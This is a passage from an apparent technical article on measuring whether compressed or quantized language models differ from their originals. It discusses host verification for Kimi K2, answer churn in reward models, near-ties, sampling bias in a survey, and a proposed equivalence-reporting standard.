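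A developer's own service is a better reference than another host. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi K2 model, found that the model performed inconsistently across hosts, according to Kimi's website. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* sends Moonshot's prompts to a host and compares the host's calls to outside tools with the official service's. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes another check, which uses maths problems with long answers to catch quantization damage that short tests miss. These checks can show that a host departs from the official behaviour, but they don't isolate edge cases or identify the cause.

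### Why churn is not a count of lost edge cases

The closest evidence with labelled hard cases comes from reward models, which score other models' answers. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that rounding one such model to 4 bits changed 119 of its 2,985 choices between two answers, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. The share of choices that changed was a few percent on easy chat questions but reached 12 to 13 percent on adversarial ones, which are designed to mislead the model. The adversarial questions resemble exceptions, because the answer that looks better is wrong. But the model may also have scored the two answers almost equally before rounding, and the comparison doesn't show which of these explains the higher rate.

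Some of the published changes may mean even less, because they only break exact ties between tokens. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* reports that the top two tokens had exactly equal scores in 0.15 to 6.21 percent of choices at 16-bit precision, depending on the model and text.

Changing the test settings can affect which questions a model gets right as much as compression does. Singh tested an uncompressed copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B without the standard markers that show where each turn in a conversation begins. This changed whether the model was right on 21.0 percent of 400 MMLU questions, compared with an average of 19.9 percent for ten quantized copies. Singh's survey avoids this problem by requiring identical prompts, but it allows different versions of the testing software.

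The survey is also not a random sample of deployed models. An older copy appears only if someone submitted both it and its base model to the leaderboard, and all the newer copies come from one company. The choice of copies can change the results a lot. A programming error initially left out many of the older comparisons, including those for copies that someone later retested. Correcting it raised the share of older comparisons with a significant difference from 17.5 to 26.5 percent.

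### A proposed reporting standard

Singh proposes that anyone who claims a compressed model is equivalent to its original should do five things:

1. Declare in advance how large a difference in accuracy is small enough to ignore.
2. Run a paired equivalence test with that tolerance.
3. Report churn as well as the net change in accuracy.
4. State how many items the test used and how many it needed.
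5. Release the item-level results.

The last step would help most with edge cases, because other researchers could label the items later and count the losses. The file for a few thousand items is only a few megabytes.

The file should include the base model's score for each possible answer so that others can identify near-ties. Developers should also run the base model a second time under slightly different conditions, such as on different hardware. If 3 percent of its answers change without compression and 5 percent change with it, compression may be responsible for only some of the changes.
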